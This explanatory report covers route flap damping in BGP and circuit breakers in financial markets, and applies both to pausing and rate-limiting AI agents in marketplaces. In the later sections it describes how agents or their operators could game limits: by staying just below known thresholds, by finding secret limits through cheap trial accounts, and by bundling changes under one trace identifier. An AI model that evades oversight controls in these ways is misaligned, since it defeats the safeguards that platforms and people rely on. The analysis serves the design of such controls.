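Engineers developed damping in 1993, and Cisco's routers offered it from 1995. A router keeps a separate penalty for each prefix and each neighbour that announces it. With Cisco's default settings, it works like this:

1. A withdrawal adds 1,000 points. A change in the route's details, such as a different path, adds 500.
2. The penalty halves every 15 minutes.
3. If the penalty exceeds 2,000, the router suppresses the route, which means that it stops using the route and stops announcing it to others. Further flaps still add points.
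4. When the penalty falls below 750, the router restores the route. If the flapping has stopped, this takes at most 60 minutes.

*Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) lists these values beside those of Juniper, another router maker. Juniper's suppression threshold is 3,000, but its routers also add 1,000 points when a route returns. The 1998 standard prescribes neither set. It counts in withdrawals instead of points, and its example suppresses a route above 1.5 withdrawals and restores it below 0.75. At 1,000 points per withdrawal, Cisco's restoration level matches the example, and its suppression threshold is a little more lenient.

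Suppose a route flaps three times in quick succession and collects 3,000 points. The time until the router restores it is:

half-life × log₂(penalty ÷ restoration level) = 15 × log₂(3,000 ÷ 750) = 30 minutes

If the flaps come two minutes apart, some of the penalty decays between them, so it peaks at about 2,740 and the route returns after 28 minutes.

Slow flapping escapes altogether. If a route drops out every T minutes, its penalty just after each withdrawal approaches:

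1,000 ÷ (1 − ½^(T/15))

The penalty for a route that drops out every 5 minutes levels off at about 4,850 points, and the router suppresses the route at the third withdrawal. If the route drops out every 15 minutes, the penalty approaches 2,000 but never exceeds it.

In theory, route flap damping is attractive for a system with no one in charge. Any network can apply it to the routes it receives. It penalizes the routes that cause the trouble and lifts the penalty automatically.

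### One change counted as four

The weakness is in what the router counts. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) works through an example with five networks, each connected to the other four. Network 1 announces a prefix. A sixth network, X, connects only to network 5.

Network 1 loses its link to the prefix and sends one withdrawal. Network 5 gives up its direct route, but it still has the routes that networks 2, 3 and 4 announced before the failure. All of them depend on the same broken link, which network 5 has no way of knowing. It tries them in turn and tells X about each choice:

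| What network 5 tells X | Points that X adds |
|---|---|
| New route through 2 and 1 | 500 |
| New route through 2, 3 and 1 | 500 |
| New route through 3, 4, 2 and 1 | 500 |
| Withdrawal | 1,000 |

After decay, the penalty totals just under 2,500, which is enough for a Cisco router at X to suppress the route. When network 1 repairs its link and announces the prefix again, X ignores the announcement until the penalty has fallen to 750, which takes about 26 minutes. A Juniper router would add another 1,000 points for the new announcement and suppress the route at that moment. X has no other connection, so it can't reach the prefix even though every link now works.

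Engineers call this search through dead routes "path hunting" or "path exploration". The networks next to the source receive the withdrawal directly and don't suppress its route, so the networks harmed are those further away.

In simulations without damping, the repaired route reached every network within 30 seconds. With damping, it took more than 33 minutes when ten networks were all connected to each other, and up to an hour in larger groups. More connections usually give a network more dead routes to try, so damping tended to cause longer delays for well-connected sites. But in a different layout, where one network connects to all the others and the rest form a chain, delays grew as the number of networks rose to seven and almost vanished beyond twelve.

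Mao and colleagues also simulated part of the real internet, where a single withdrawal led to suppression in 11 of 50 runs. They searched one day of public routing records and found 8,533 sequences in which a route grew longer at least four times before a withdrawal. Such a sequence could trigger damping, but the records don't show how often it did.

### From shared settings to switching off

Operators saw the symptoms before they could explain them. *RIPE Routing-WG Recommendations for Coordinated Route-flap Damping Parameters* (Panigl, Schmitz and colleagues, 2001) describes a customer whose line Panigl moved from one modem to another. The move caused one flap, but another network's routers counted four and cut the customer off. Another time, a failed software upgrade caused three flaps in ten minutes, and some networks suppressed Panigl's smaller prefixes for more than three hours.

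RIPE, a forum of mostly European network operators, had responded with a common set of settings. Under the 2001 version, routers were not to suppress a route before its fourth flap. The outage was limited to 30 minutes for large prefixes and an hour for the smallest. The settings also exempted "golden networks", such as those of the root name servers, which the internet's naming system depends on. Some providers copied the list of exemptions without checking that the addresses were still correct.

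Operators had good reasons to coordinate their damping settings. If distant networks damp more harshly than a customer's own provider, the customer can reach nearby sites but not remote ones, and has trouble finding out why. After repairing the fault, the provider can clear the penalty on its own router, but it has to contact operators all over the internet to get the others cleared.

Shared settings made damping more consistent but did not make the flap count more accurate. In the five-network example, X follows RIPE's recommendation to wait for four flaps before acting, but it counts four flaps from a single withdrawal. In *Route Flap Damping* (2002), a message to RIPE's routing group, Panigl acknowledged that the group's recommendations had described the problem without analysing it, and proposed that RIPE endorse Mao and colleagues' conclusion.

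Mao and colleagues suggested a repair called selective damping. Each announcement would include how much the sender prefers the new route to the old one. A run of steadily worse routes suggests path hunting, so the receiver would add no penalty points for it. In simulations, this ended the false suppressions, and routers still suppressed a truly flapping route after at most eight extra messages. But it needed information that BGP didn't carry between networks. Tony Barber, who had designed RIPE's first set of shared settings, replied to Panigl that ideal damping would have to identify the original withdrawal, and that redesigning the protocol to do that was a non-starter.

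By 2006, router makers had done nothing to adopt the repair. Smith and Panigl reported that a single withdrawal had produced 41 BGP events a few networks away. Routers had also become powerful enough that flaps no longer threatened to overwhelm them. Smith and Panigl concluded that "the cure has become worse than the disease", and RIPE withdrew its settings and recommended against damping.

Many networks kept damping on, and in June 2007 it disrupted a conference of the North American Network Operators' Group. The conference connected through two providers in case one failed. When one of them briefly lost and restored its route, other networks turned that one flap into many, and several global providers suppressed the conference's prefix entirely, so the second connection couldn't help. Bush, an engineer who had publicised Mao's findings, told operators to turn damping off, writing that "you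 are damaging your customers and others' customers". Damping saved a network's own routers some work, but much of the harm fell on people elsewhere.

### Raising the threshold

Damping could still be useful, because a few routes flapped almost constantly. In *Route Flap Damping Made Usable*, Pelsser, Maennel and colleagues looked for a threshold that would suppress only those routes. They used a Cisco router with software modified to calculate penalties as usual but never suppress a route. For a week in autumn 2010, the router received live announcements from a major provider and a large internet exchange.

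Only 3 percent of prefixes caused 36 percent of the updates. The router's records also show what different thresholds would have done:

| Threshold | Share suppressed, by snapshots | Share suppressed, by distinct prefixes | Reduction in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14% | 13.16% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 4.2% | 3.42% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 2.1% | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.63% | 0.22% | 11% |
| 18,000 | 0.32% | 0.09% | 8% |

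The two shares differ because one counts penalty readings and the other counts distinct prefixes. The researchers recorded every prefix's penalty at regular intervals, and the snapshot column gives the share of those readings that were above the threshold. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (Bush, Pelsser and colleagues, 2013) describes the same figures as shares of prefixes, which is slightly inaccurate. The distinct-prefix column comes from the 2014 standard and makes the higher thresholds look even better.

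Raising the suppression threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 points gives up more than half of the reduction in updates, but spares 90 percent of the prefixes that the lower threshold would suppress. Of the prefixes that went above 2,000, 68 percent spent no more than an hour there during the week, and the researchers suspected that many had suffered a single event followed by path hunting. The highest-scoring prefix reached 48,000. Because the chronically unstable prefixes scored so much higher than the rest, a higher threshold could separate them reasonably well, even though it is a cruder solution than selective damping.

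Cisco's routers capped the penalty at 750 × 2⁴ = 12,000 points to guarantee that a quiet route would be restored within 60 minutes, which is four half-lives. With that cap, no route could ever exceed a threshold of 12,000, so the researchers asked router makers to raise it.

In 2013, RIPE changed its advice to recommend a threshold of at least 6,000. The 2014 standard recommended the same minimum, with 12,000 for cautious operators. The evidence was fairly thin for a global recommendation, since it came from one router that did not suppress routes. Replaying records from ten other places gave a similar spread of penalties, but nobody had shown what would happen when many networks damped at once.

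### The old defaults survive

However, the 2014 standard called for router makers to keep their existing default values so that existing configurations wouldn't break. An operator who switched on damping without changing the threshold still got the old default of 2,000 or 3,000.

For years, nobody knew how many networks used route flap damping. Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020), in *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, measured this by making routes flap on purpose. They withdrew and announced test prefixes from seven places around the world at fixed intervals for two hours, then stopped for several hours. If a network along the path damped the route, the announcements stopped arriving partway through the two hours, and a single late one arrived during the pause, once the penalty had decayed far enough.

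This showed which paths included a network that damped, but not which network. To estimate which networks damped, the researchers compared many overlapping paths statistically. When they checked the results against replies from 73 operators, the method had found 13 of the 15 networks that damped, with no false positives.

About 9 percent of the measured networks used damping. The true share is probably higher, since the method could not detect networks that damp only their customers. Answers from almost 50 operators suggested that about 60 percent of those using damping kept the router makers' default settings. The measurements support this, because many more networks suppressed the test routes when the interval between updates fell from 10 minutes to 5, which is frequent enough to trigger the old default thresholds. According to APNIC's *A look at Route Flap Damping in the wild* (2020),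 some operators kept the defaults because they didn't expect router makers to ship harmful ones.

In a 2010 discussion on a RIPE mailing list, an operator complained that newcomers still switched on damping after reading old documentation. Randy Bush (2010) concluded that operators should be careful what they recommend.

Operators still disagree about how common damping is. In March 2026, Saku Ytti (2026) told other operators that almost nobody uses it, and Randy Bush (2026) replied by citing the 9 percent figure from the 2020 study. No newer measurement has settled the matter. Ytti added that some prefixes still cause thousands of updates a day, so operators have learned to tolerate flapping more than they have fixed it.

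### Penalty points for agents

A marketplace for AI agents could easily copy this algorithm, along with its mistake. Suppose a hotel's agent withdraws its last room. A travel-planning agent that had offered the room to a customer finds three resellers still listing it because their listings are outdated. The agent offers the room through each reseller in turn, then reports that there is no room. A platform that adds penalty points for every changed offer counts four changes and may suspend the travel-planning agent, although only one room became unavailable. An agent that dealt with fewer resellers would have received fewer points.

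To avoid this, the platform would have to count original events instead of messages. BGP had no place to record the original event, but agent protocols are younger and easier to change. With MCP's trace identifiers, a platform could group the changes caused by one event and charge for it once. However, agents would then have a reason to put unrelated changes under one identifier, so the platform would need to issue the identifiers itself or check that the changes belonged together.

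A platform can also test its threshold before enforcing it. The 2014 standard allows routers to calculate penalties without suppressing routes, much as the modified router did in the 2010 measurements. A marketplace could run its rule this way for a few weeks and see which agents it would have suspended. If a rule meant for a handful of faulty agents would have caught 14 percent of all agents, the threshold is probably too low. The test would take little effort, so there seems to be little reason to skip it.

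Complete suppression may also be too harsh. Ytti has argued since 2007 that routers should make an unstable route less preferred, so that traffic uses a steadier route if one exists. The 1998 standard suggests suppressing a route less readily when there is no alternative. A marketplace could similarly list an erratic headphone seller below its steadier rivals. Shoppers' agents could still buy there if nobody else had the headphones. Ranking sellers this way would protect buyers better than it protects the marketplace's servers, which would still have to process every change.

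A protocol's initial values may stay in use for a long time. Seven years after RIPE raised its recommended threshold, networks run by trained engineers were still using harmful defaults. It's therefore better to ship an agent library with cautious values, or none, until somebody has measured real traffic.

### Where agents differ from routes

Operators could abandon damping because faster routers had solved most of the original problem. Agent platforms can likewise add servers to handle floods of requests. But more computing power doesn't help against a price war, and might only let the agents cut prices faster.

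A bigger difference is how easily the penalized party can change identity. A network can't easily swap its prefix for a new one each time it collects a penalty, because its customers and services depend on those addresses. An agent's operator may be able to open another account for about 10 cents. BGP has had a milder version of this problem. *Announcing BGP troubleshooting work for ISPs* reports that persistently flapping prefixes caused more than 15 percent of the updates at AT&T even with damping switched on. It attributes this to damping being tied to a session, the connection between two routers. Presumably, a route that came back over a new session started with no penalty. For agents, the penalty would have to attach to a verified principal, which would be difficult to arrange.

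An agent, or the person who runs it, can also find the limit by trial and error and stay just below it, whereas the threshold has no effect on how often a faulty line fails. Under Cisco's old settings, a pricing agent that received 1,000 penalty points for each price change could make one every 16 minutes without ever being suspended. That is 90 changes a day, enough for two rival agents to conduct a damaging price war.

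Attackers can also exploit the penalties. Pelsser and colleagues note in the 2014 standard that an attacker can fake flaps to make other networks suppress a victim's prefix. Higher thresholds make this slightly harder. On a marketplace that penalises sellers for unstable stock, a rival's agents could repeatedly order and cancel a seller's last pair of headphones until the marketplace suspended the seller.

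## What should trigger a pause when there is no price to watch?

Penalty points apply to individual agents, but a pause stops many agents at once, so somebody has to decide when the whole group is in trouble. Agents have no counterpart to the S&P 500 index, so whoever runs the pause has to choose another measure.

### Candidate signals

Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for a rapid rise in transactions between agents, for a group of agents that takes an unusual share of some resource, and for a jump in the rate at which agents create new tools. Reid and colleagues would look for consumers' agents that all switch sellers together. Message volume, error rates and losses are other options. Each signal can also rise for a harmless reason:

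| Signal | A cascade that would raise it | An innocent event that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction frequency | Agents buy because other agents' purchases have moved the price | A popular new product goes on sale |
| Message volume | Two agents keep answering each other | A software release makes agents send more status updates |
| Concentration of resources | A runaway group of agents takes most of a host's computing capacity | A large company closes its annual accounts |
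| Similarity of actions | Thousands of agents follow the same planted instruction | A storm closes an airport and everyone's agent rebooks |
| Error rates | Failed requests and retries overload a server | A shop redesigns its checkout page and every agent's first attempt fails |
| Losses | Agents rush to buy goods they can't return | Sellers clear old stock below cost |

Harmless activity often looks like a cascade because a cascade consists of ordinary actions. A shopper's agent places the same order whether the seller planned the discount or cut the price in response to another agent, so a platform can't tell which happened by counting orders.

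Losses come closest to measuring the harm, but the figures tend to arrive late. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, a breaker with late data achieved very little. Error rates are available immediately, but they can count one fault many times because each retry on a broken page adds another error. Routers similarly counted one fault many times when routes flapped.

### One real alarm in a hundred

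Even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if cascades are rare. Suppose a cascade occurs in 1 of every 10,000 hours, or about once in 14 months. A detector catches 99 percent of cascades and misfires in 1 percent of quiet hours. Over 10,000 hours, on average:

real alarms = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

share of alarms that are real = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1 percent

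An operator who paused everything at each alarm would pause for a false alarm about every four days. Catching more cascades would hardly help, since the detector already catches nearly all of them. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to raise a false alarm in only about 1 of every 10,000 quiet hours.

These figures are invented, and there are no records yet from which to estimate how often cascades among agents will occur. If cascades came once in 100 hours, half of the same detector's alarms would be real. An operator needs some idea of that frequency to set a sensible threshold.

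Requiring two signals at once removes fewer false alarms when the signals tend to rise together, as those in the table do. A headphone launch, for example, brings more orders, more messages and more agents doing the same thing. If a second detector were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, both would misfire together in about one quiet hour in 10,000, and about half the joint alarms would be real. If the second detector instead misfires in half of the hours in which the first one does, about 50 false alarms remain per 10,000 quiet hours, and only 2 percent of the joint alarms are real.

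Sellers and software companies could warn a marketplace of planned launches and releases, which would explain many alarms. The marketplace still couldn't ignore the signal on those days, because a launch can also start a real cascade.

### Slow down first, stop last

When most alarms are false, the first response should do little damage. Tomašev and colleagues propose tiered responses. The mildest raises transaction costs or imposes rate limits on particular fast-moving agents, or on one part of the market. The most severe pauses all non-essential activity. After a halt, people or automated tools analyse the anomaly, and full activity resumes once they have classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

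The information needed grows with each tier:

| Step | What somebody has to observe | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow one agent | Its rate of requests or orders | Its provider or the marketplace, each for its own traffic |
| Slow one part of a market, such as headphone sales | All orders and price changes there | The marketplace, if the trade stays on its site |
| Pause everything non-essential | Activity across all companies, and which tasks are essential | The overseers of a closed agent economy; on the open internet, nobody at present |
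| Resume | What caused the anomaly, and whether the cause has gone | Investigators with logs from every company involved |

Reid and colleagues propose that companies sharing an environment pool their data to measure the whole population, because no single company can see the whole pattern. They add that the infrastructure for this doesn't exist in the open tier.

The first two tiers are therefore the practical ones for now. A fee has an advantage over a fixed limit, because a marketplace could raise it gradually as traffic grows, without having to decide when a cascade has begun. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sends 50 messages to buy headphones pays 5 cents, while two agents stuck in a loop of 100,000 messages cost their principals $100.

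Waiting for a diagnosis before resuming makes sense if the cause would otherwise start the trouble again, but it makes the length of a halt unpredictable. The exchanges' 15-minute halts end whether or not anyone has found the cause. Tracing a cascade through several companies' logs could take days, and the proposal sets no maximum length for a halt.

### 400 trading agents and a fake headline

Only a few researchers have tested automatic triggers on groups of AI agents. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, did so in a simulated stock market, where there is a price to watch. They first gave three AI models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 300 shares and asked each for one order under varying conditions. When the prompt included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company, Luna sold in 77 percent of cases and the other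 two models sold every time. Nearly every sale covered all 300 shares.

The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100, with up to 800 agents that bought and sold as one of the models had. Each agent decided every four minutes, at staggered times. Other simulated traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, which tended to push it back up. Ten minutes into the hour, the researchers introduced the fake headline, a moderate wave of selling, or a large one that resembled the crash of 2010.

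Wang and Saxena tried three controls of their own:

- An order freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually far within a minute. The threshold is three standard deviations, or three times the typical one-minute movement in a calm market.
- Hard limits stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of the value of a full holding, and prevent it from holding more than 300 shares.
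- A second-source rule stops agents from acting on a headline that only one source reports.

The freeze and the hard limits operate outside the AI model, so they don't have to wait for its answer. The researchers also tested the exchanges' own limit up-limit down pause. With 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek, the average deepest fall in price was:

| Controls | Fake headline | Moderate selling | Large crash |
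|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second-source rule | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The second-source rule worked perfectly against the headline and did nothing about the waves of selling, in which the agents were responding to the price. It also needs to reach nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still caused a crash of at least 5 percent in 88 percent of runs. The freeze helped against all three shocks because it didn't depend on what had started the fall.

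The exchange pause never began in any of the 300 headline runs because its price band moves with the recent average price. If the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the five-minute average drops to $96.80 and the lower edge of a 5 percent band drops to $91.96, so the price loses 8 percent without touching the edge. A trigger for agents that compared message volume with the last few minutes' average could miss a gradual build-up in the same way. Comparing volume with the same hour a week earlier would catch the build-up, but would also raise an alarm at every product launch.

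The simulated agents mostly followed a table of the models' earlier answers. As a check, the researchers had Luna make more than 10,000 live decisions after the headline, in response to prices its own agents had already moved. The market crashed in 14 of 15 runs, as many as with the table. The timing of decisions mattered more. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of headline runs, but 600 crashed it in 97 percent. Real agents don't share a four-minute cycle, so the number needed for a crash is probably higher than the main results suggest.

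### Why a limit should stop an agent, not make it sell

The hard limits leave an agent with the shares it already holds. Many human investors use a stop-loss instead, an order that sells automatically once the price has fallen to a set level. When Wang and Saxena gave their agents stop-losses at the same 3 percent, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales pushed the price down to other agents' thresholds, and each new round of sales triggered more. Adding the freeze didn't help in the large crash, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

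A stop-loss order protects an investor if few others use one. When hundreds are in use, the orders drive the price down, because each one responds to a fall by selling. Agents outside finance could have rules with the same flaw. If every travel-planning agent cancels its bookings when a hotel's cancellation rate passes 10 percent, a few cancellations could empty the hotel. A rule that only stopped new bookings would leave existing ones in place.

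Stopping trades could in principle trap investors in a share whose price should fall. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the share's true value by 8 percent. Without controls, the agents' selling pushed the price about 10 percent below the new value, and their investors lost more than they would have by holding the share. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1 percent of the new value.

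### Three standard deviations or five

The freeze did so much better than the exchange pause partly because it was far more sensitive. Judging by the random noise in the simulated price, three standard deviations come to a fall of roughly 0.2 percent in a minute. Agents can cause a fall that small by trading normally, which led to false halts. Raising the threshold made them less frequent:

| Model the 400 agents followed | False halts per calm hour at three standard deviations | At five |
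|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Luna | None, because its agents didn't trade | None |

Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so DeepSeek's agents spent about 6 minutes of a calm hour frozen at the lower threshold and 2 at the higher. Raising the threshold reduced protection only slightly. Together with the hard limits, the higher threshold kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

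For Gemini's agents, which often bought after small dips, the same change still left about 15 frozen minutes an hour. A threshold that suits one model can therefore be wrong for another, and a marketplace might have to adjust its threshold whenever many customers switched models. Even DeepSeek's 0.2 false halts an hour is high by the standard of the earlier calculation, because if a cascade comes once in 10,000 hours, there would be about 2,000 false halts for each real one.

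### How much of this applies without a price?

A share price combines the trades of every agent, whichever company runs it, and everyone can see the result. In the simulation, the researchers also knew that the share was worth $100, so they could tell a false halt from a justified one. Nobody knows the correct number of messages for agents to exchange in an hour. The experiment's thresholds and false-halt rates therefore provide very little evidence about a pause based on messages or tool calls.

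Some agent activity does have prices. A marketplace could stop automatic price changes for a headphone model whose price had fallen 15 percent in an hour, although it could track only the listings on its own site. The experiment is a closer guide in this case, but a shop has fewer buyers waiting to correct a mistaken price than a stock market does.

The arguments for limits that stop an agent, and for keeping the trigger outside the AI model, don't depend on prices. Wang and Saxena suggest, but didn't test, counterparts in other fields, such as revoking a coding agent's access credentials without waiting for the model to respond. Their reasoning is sound, though. When their trading agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the large crash deepened from 17.3 to 35.9 percent, so a faster model can't replace an independent stop.

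### Should the threshold be secret?

US exchanges publish the exact price falls that halt trading, but Reid and colleagues argue that when agents share a resource, the conditions that trigger a slowdown or pause must be hidden, or agents will game them. Tomašev and colleagues agree. They would keep the conditions secret and change them over time, which they compare to a financial audit. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. An advanced agent could, for example, keep its bursts of transactions just below a known threshold.

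Research on stock markets gives another reason for secrecy. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market in which investors know that trading will stop at a certain price. As the price nears that threshold, some investors sell early because they won't be able to sell during the halt, whatever news arrives. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer and gives others a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the model, halts can leave investors better or worse off overall.

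The researchers compared the model with trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, that as the market approached a halt, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased. These patterns fit the model, but a market that has already fallen several percent would probably be volatile even without a threshold.

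Under China's new rules in January 2016, a 5 percent fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7 percent fall ended it for the day. The rules halted the market on two of their first four trading days, and the authorities quickly abolished them. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, consider it possible that investors rushed to sell because they feared being unable to sell later. Prices had also been unstable before the rules began, so the thresholds may have been too tight for that market. The United States had earlier set its threshold too high. The crash of May 2010 stopped at 9.2 percent, just short of the 10 percent that would then have halted trading, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020).

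Hui Chen, one of the researchers, told Vereckey that a trigger shouldn't depend on the price level alone and that regulators should look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. Chen saw no obvious signs of it before the four US halts of March 2020. The WFE, the exchanges' industry body, studied the same halts and judged them effective. Changing the trigger may also weaken the magnet effect. In the *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* model, the effect is weaker when a halt depends on volatility than when it depends on price.

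Agents could rush in the same way. Suppose a marketplace announces that it will pause all sales at 10,000 orders an hour, and orders reach 9,000. Another 2,000 agents have until the evening to buy for their shoppers. Their best move is to order now, and those orders trigger the pause. If the threshold were secret, they would have no particular reason to hurry at 9,000.

Guillaumie and colleagues point out that secrecy also has a drawback, because traders are more willing to keep buying and selling if they can predict when a pause will end. They found no clear evidence on whether publishing the details helps or harms a market. Draft rules from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, would require exchanges to explain publicly how their halts work and what happens during one, but would let them give the detailed settings only to national regulators, once a year.

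A secret limit on individual agents is also easy to discover. If a marketplace slows any agent that exceeds some rate between 1 and 1,000 orders an hour, an operator can try 500, then 250 or 750, and find the exact figure in about ten attempts. At 10 cents for each new account, the search costs about a dollar. Hiding the limit mostly inconveniences honest developers, who need the number to keep their agents within it. An agent that stays just below the limit is still complying with it.

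The threshold for a general pause is harder to find by experiment than the limits for individual agents, because one operator would have to move the total for the whole marketplace. It is also the threshold that could set off a rush to act before the pause. A marketplace could publish its limits for individual agents, the length of a pause and the procedure for reopening, but show the exact threshold for a general pause only to an outside auditor.

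## What does an unnecessary halt cost?

A halt stops useful activity as well as harmful activity, and it can mislead people who remain active elsewhere. US exchanges learned how much this matters on Monday, 24 August 2015, when they paused individual securities 1,278 times. A typical day had 39 pauses, according to *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) report (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016).

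Most of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds (ETFs). An ETF holds a basket of shares or other assets, and investors trade shares in the fund on an exchange. The fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because trading firms profit from any gap. If a fund trades at $95 and its basket is worth $100, a firm can buy the fund and sell the basket. To do that, the firm has to know what the basket is worth.

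### The morning of 24 August

Share prices in Asia had fallen sharply overnight. By 9:25 a.m. in New York, S&P 500 futures had dropped 5 percent, the most their rules allowed before the stock market opened, and trading in them stopped until 9:30, according to a summary of the SEC staff's research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

At 9:30, Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, the main exchange for ETFs, opened electronically. The NYSE opens some shares by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies. The rest were already trading on other exchanges, but firms that price ETFs lacked the opening prices they usually rely on. SPY, the most heavily traded ETF, opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close and was down 7.8 percent by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

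The official S&P 500 index understated the fall because it used Friday's closing prices for stocks that hadn't yet opened on the NYSE. The index fell 5.2 percent at most, while the stocks in SPY's basket fell 8 percent at current prices. The market-wide halt requires a 7 percent fall in the official index, so it never began.

Business Recorder reported an early count of more than 1,250 single-security pauses in 455 stocks and ETFs, nearly three each. *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (InvestmentNews, 2016) gives the SEC staff's final count as 1,278 pauses, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, a category that consists mostly of ETFs. Many of these products paused again soon after they reopened. On NYSE Arca, 79 securities paused at least five times each. One fund designed to have low volatility paused 11 times.

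Some investors sold at very poor prices. The iShares S&P 500 ETF tracks the same index as SPY, but its lowest price implied an index level of 1,480, compared with 1,829 for SPY. That 19 percent gap is calculated from figures in *Market Structure Risks Revealed in August 2015*, a comment letter to the SEC that is highly critical of ETFs. Theodore Feight, a financial adviser, had set stop-loss orders to sell clients' funds after a 15 percent fall, but the orders went through at losses of about 30 percent. Most prices had recovered by midday.

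### How much of this did the pauses cause?

The selling started before any pause. In the first half hour, investors on the NYSE traded 6.5 times as many shares as usual through market orders, which accept whatever price is available. The number of ETF shares that traders were offering to buy or sell near the current price fell by more than 90 percent in the opening minutes.

Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, tested how far these two changes explain the pauses. The two SEC economists counted 302 paused ETFs out of 1,569 and analysed 926 funds in detail. They ranked the funds on several measures and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter:

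| Measure | How much likelier the top quarter was to pause |
|---|---|
| Jump in trading volume | 7 times |
| Drop in orders waiting to trade | 5 times |
| Correlation with the S&P 500 | 21 times |

Gerig and Murphy concluded that heavy trading and a shortage of waiting orders together drove the price swings. Investors who wanted to get out quickly probably found funds that follow the whole market easiest to sell. The study's most striking result is a model that perfectly separated 20 similar funds into those that paused and those that didn't, but a model with four factors can fit 20 cases fairly easily. The study explains why funds reached their price bands, but not what the pauses did to prices afterwards.

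The NYSE's late openings don't fully explain the discounts either. QQQ, an ETF that holds only Nasdaq-listed shares, traded well below the value of its basket until 9:37, although those shares had all opened on time. Wilson and colleagues had an interest in making this point, because they were defending their own exchange's opening procedure. But the SEC staff also pointed to QQQ, and Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, notes that QQQ's discount was as large as the iShares fund's.

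The best evidence against the pauses is that more than 60 percent of them came when prices were rising. The price bands were twice as wide as usual for the first 15 minutes of the day, and most of these upward pauses came after the bands narrowed at 9:45. Suppose a large ETF opened at $100 and fell 10 percent, to $90, without leaving its band. After 9:45, the band was only 5 percent, so buyers trying to push the price straight back to $100 had to stop at $94.50. If the fund reopened at that price after a pause, the next limit was $99.23, so it needed a second pause before it could return to $100.

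The pauses also affected other trading. Firms that usually buy and sell ETFs told the NYSE's consultants that pauses in related securities made the funds harder to price and their risks harder to offset. They also blamed short-selling restrictions, fear of a market-wide halt and the possibility that exchanges would cancel trades. Some of their automated systems probably mistook the extreme prices for faulty data and shut down. These firms had reason to blame the rules for their own absence, but the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) gives their account some support. When an ETF paused, trading in its options had to stop too, and those options also went without firm quotes for longer while the fund was trading. The pauses may not have caused those longer gaps, however, since a fund in trouble is more likely both to pause and to have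 a poor options market.

Browne (2015), an ETF trading executive, surveyed clients and other market participants two weeks after the event. Respondents credited the pauses with preventing many mistaken trades but said that five minutes was too short for prices to settle and that the rules had slowed the recovery. On the evidence, it seems most plausible that heavy selling and a lack of buyers caused the initial fall and that the pauses then prolonged the disruption, though nobody has measured by how much.

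### What the exchanges changed

The exchanges first changed how they set the day's opening price band. If a security had no opening trade, the old rule centered the band on the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. For a share that had closed at $20, early quotes of $10 and $50 would give a midpoint of $30, and a 20 percent band would run from $24 to $36, excluding a trade at the sensible price of $20. The new rule used the previous close instead. Wilson and colleagues expected this to remove 80 to 90 percent of the spurious pauses, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) reports that pauses fell significantly.

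A second set of changes, in November 2017, dealt with repeated pauses. Previously, other exchanges could resume trading a share after ten minutes even if the exchange that listed it hadn't reopened trading. *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (Federal Register, 2017) requires them to wait for the listing exchange's auction, which brings buyers and sellers together in one place. If too many orders remain unmatched, the listing exchange extends the auction and widens the range of prices it will accept. If a technical failure prevents the listing exchange from reopening, other exchanges may resume trading, with price bands three times the normal width for the first 30 seconds.

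The 2019 order also ended the double-width bands at the open. More than a fifth of all pauses and near-pauses had occurred in the five minutes after the bands narrowed each morning.

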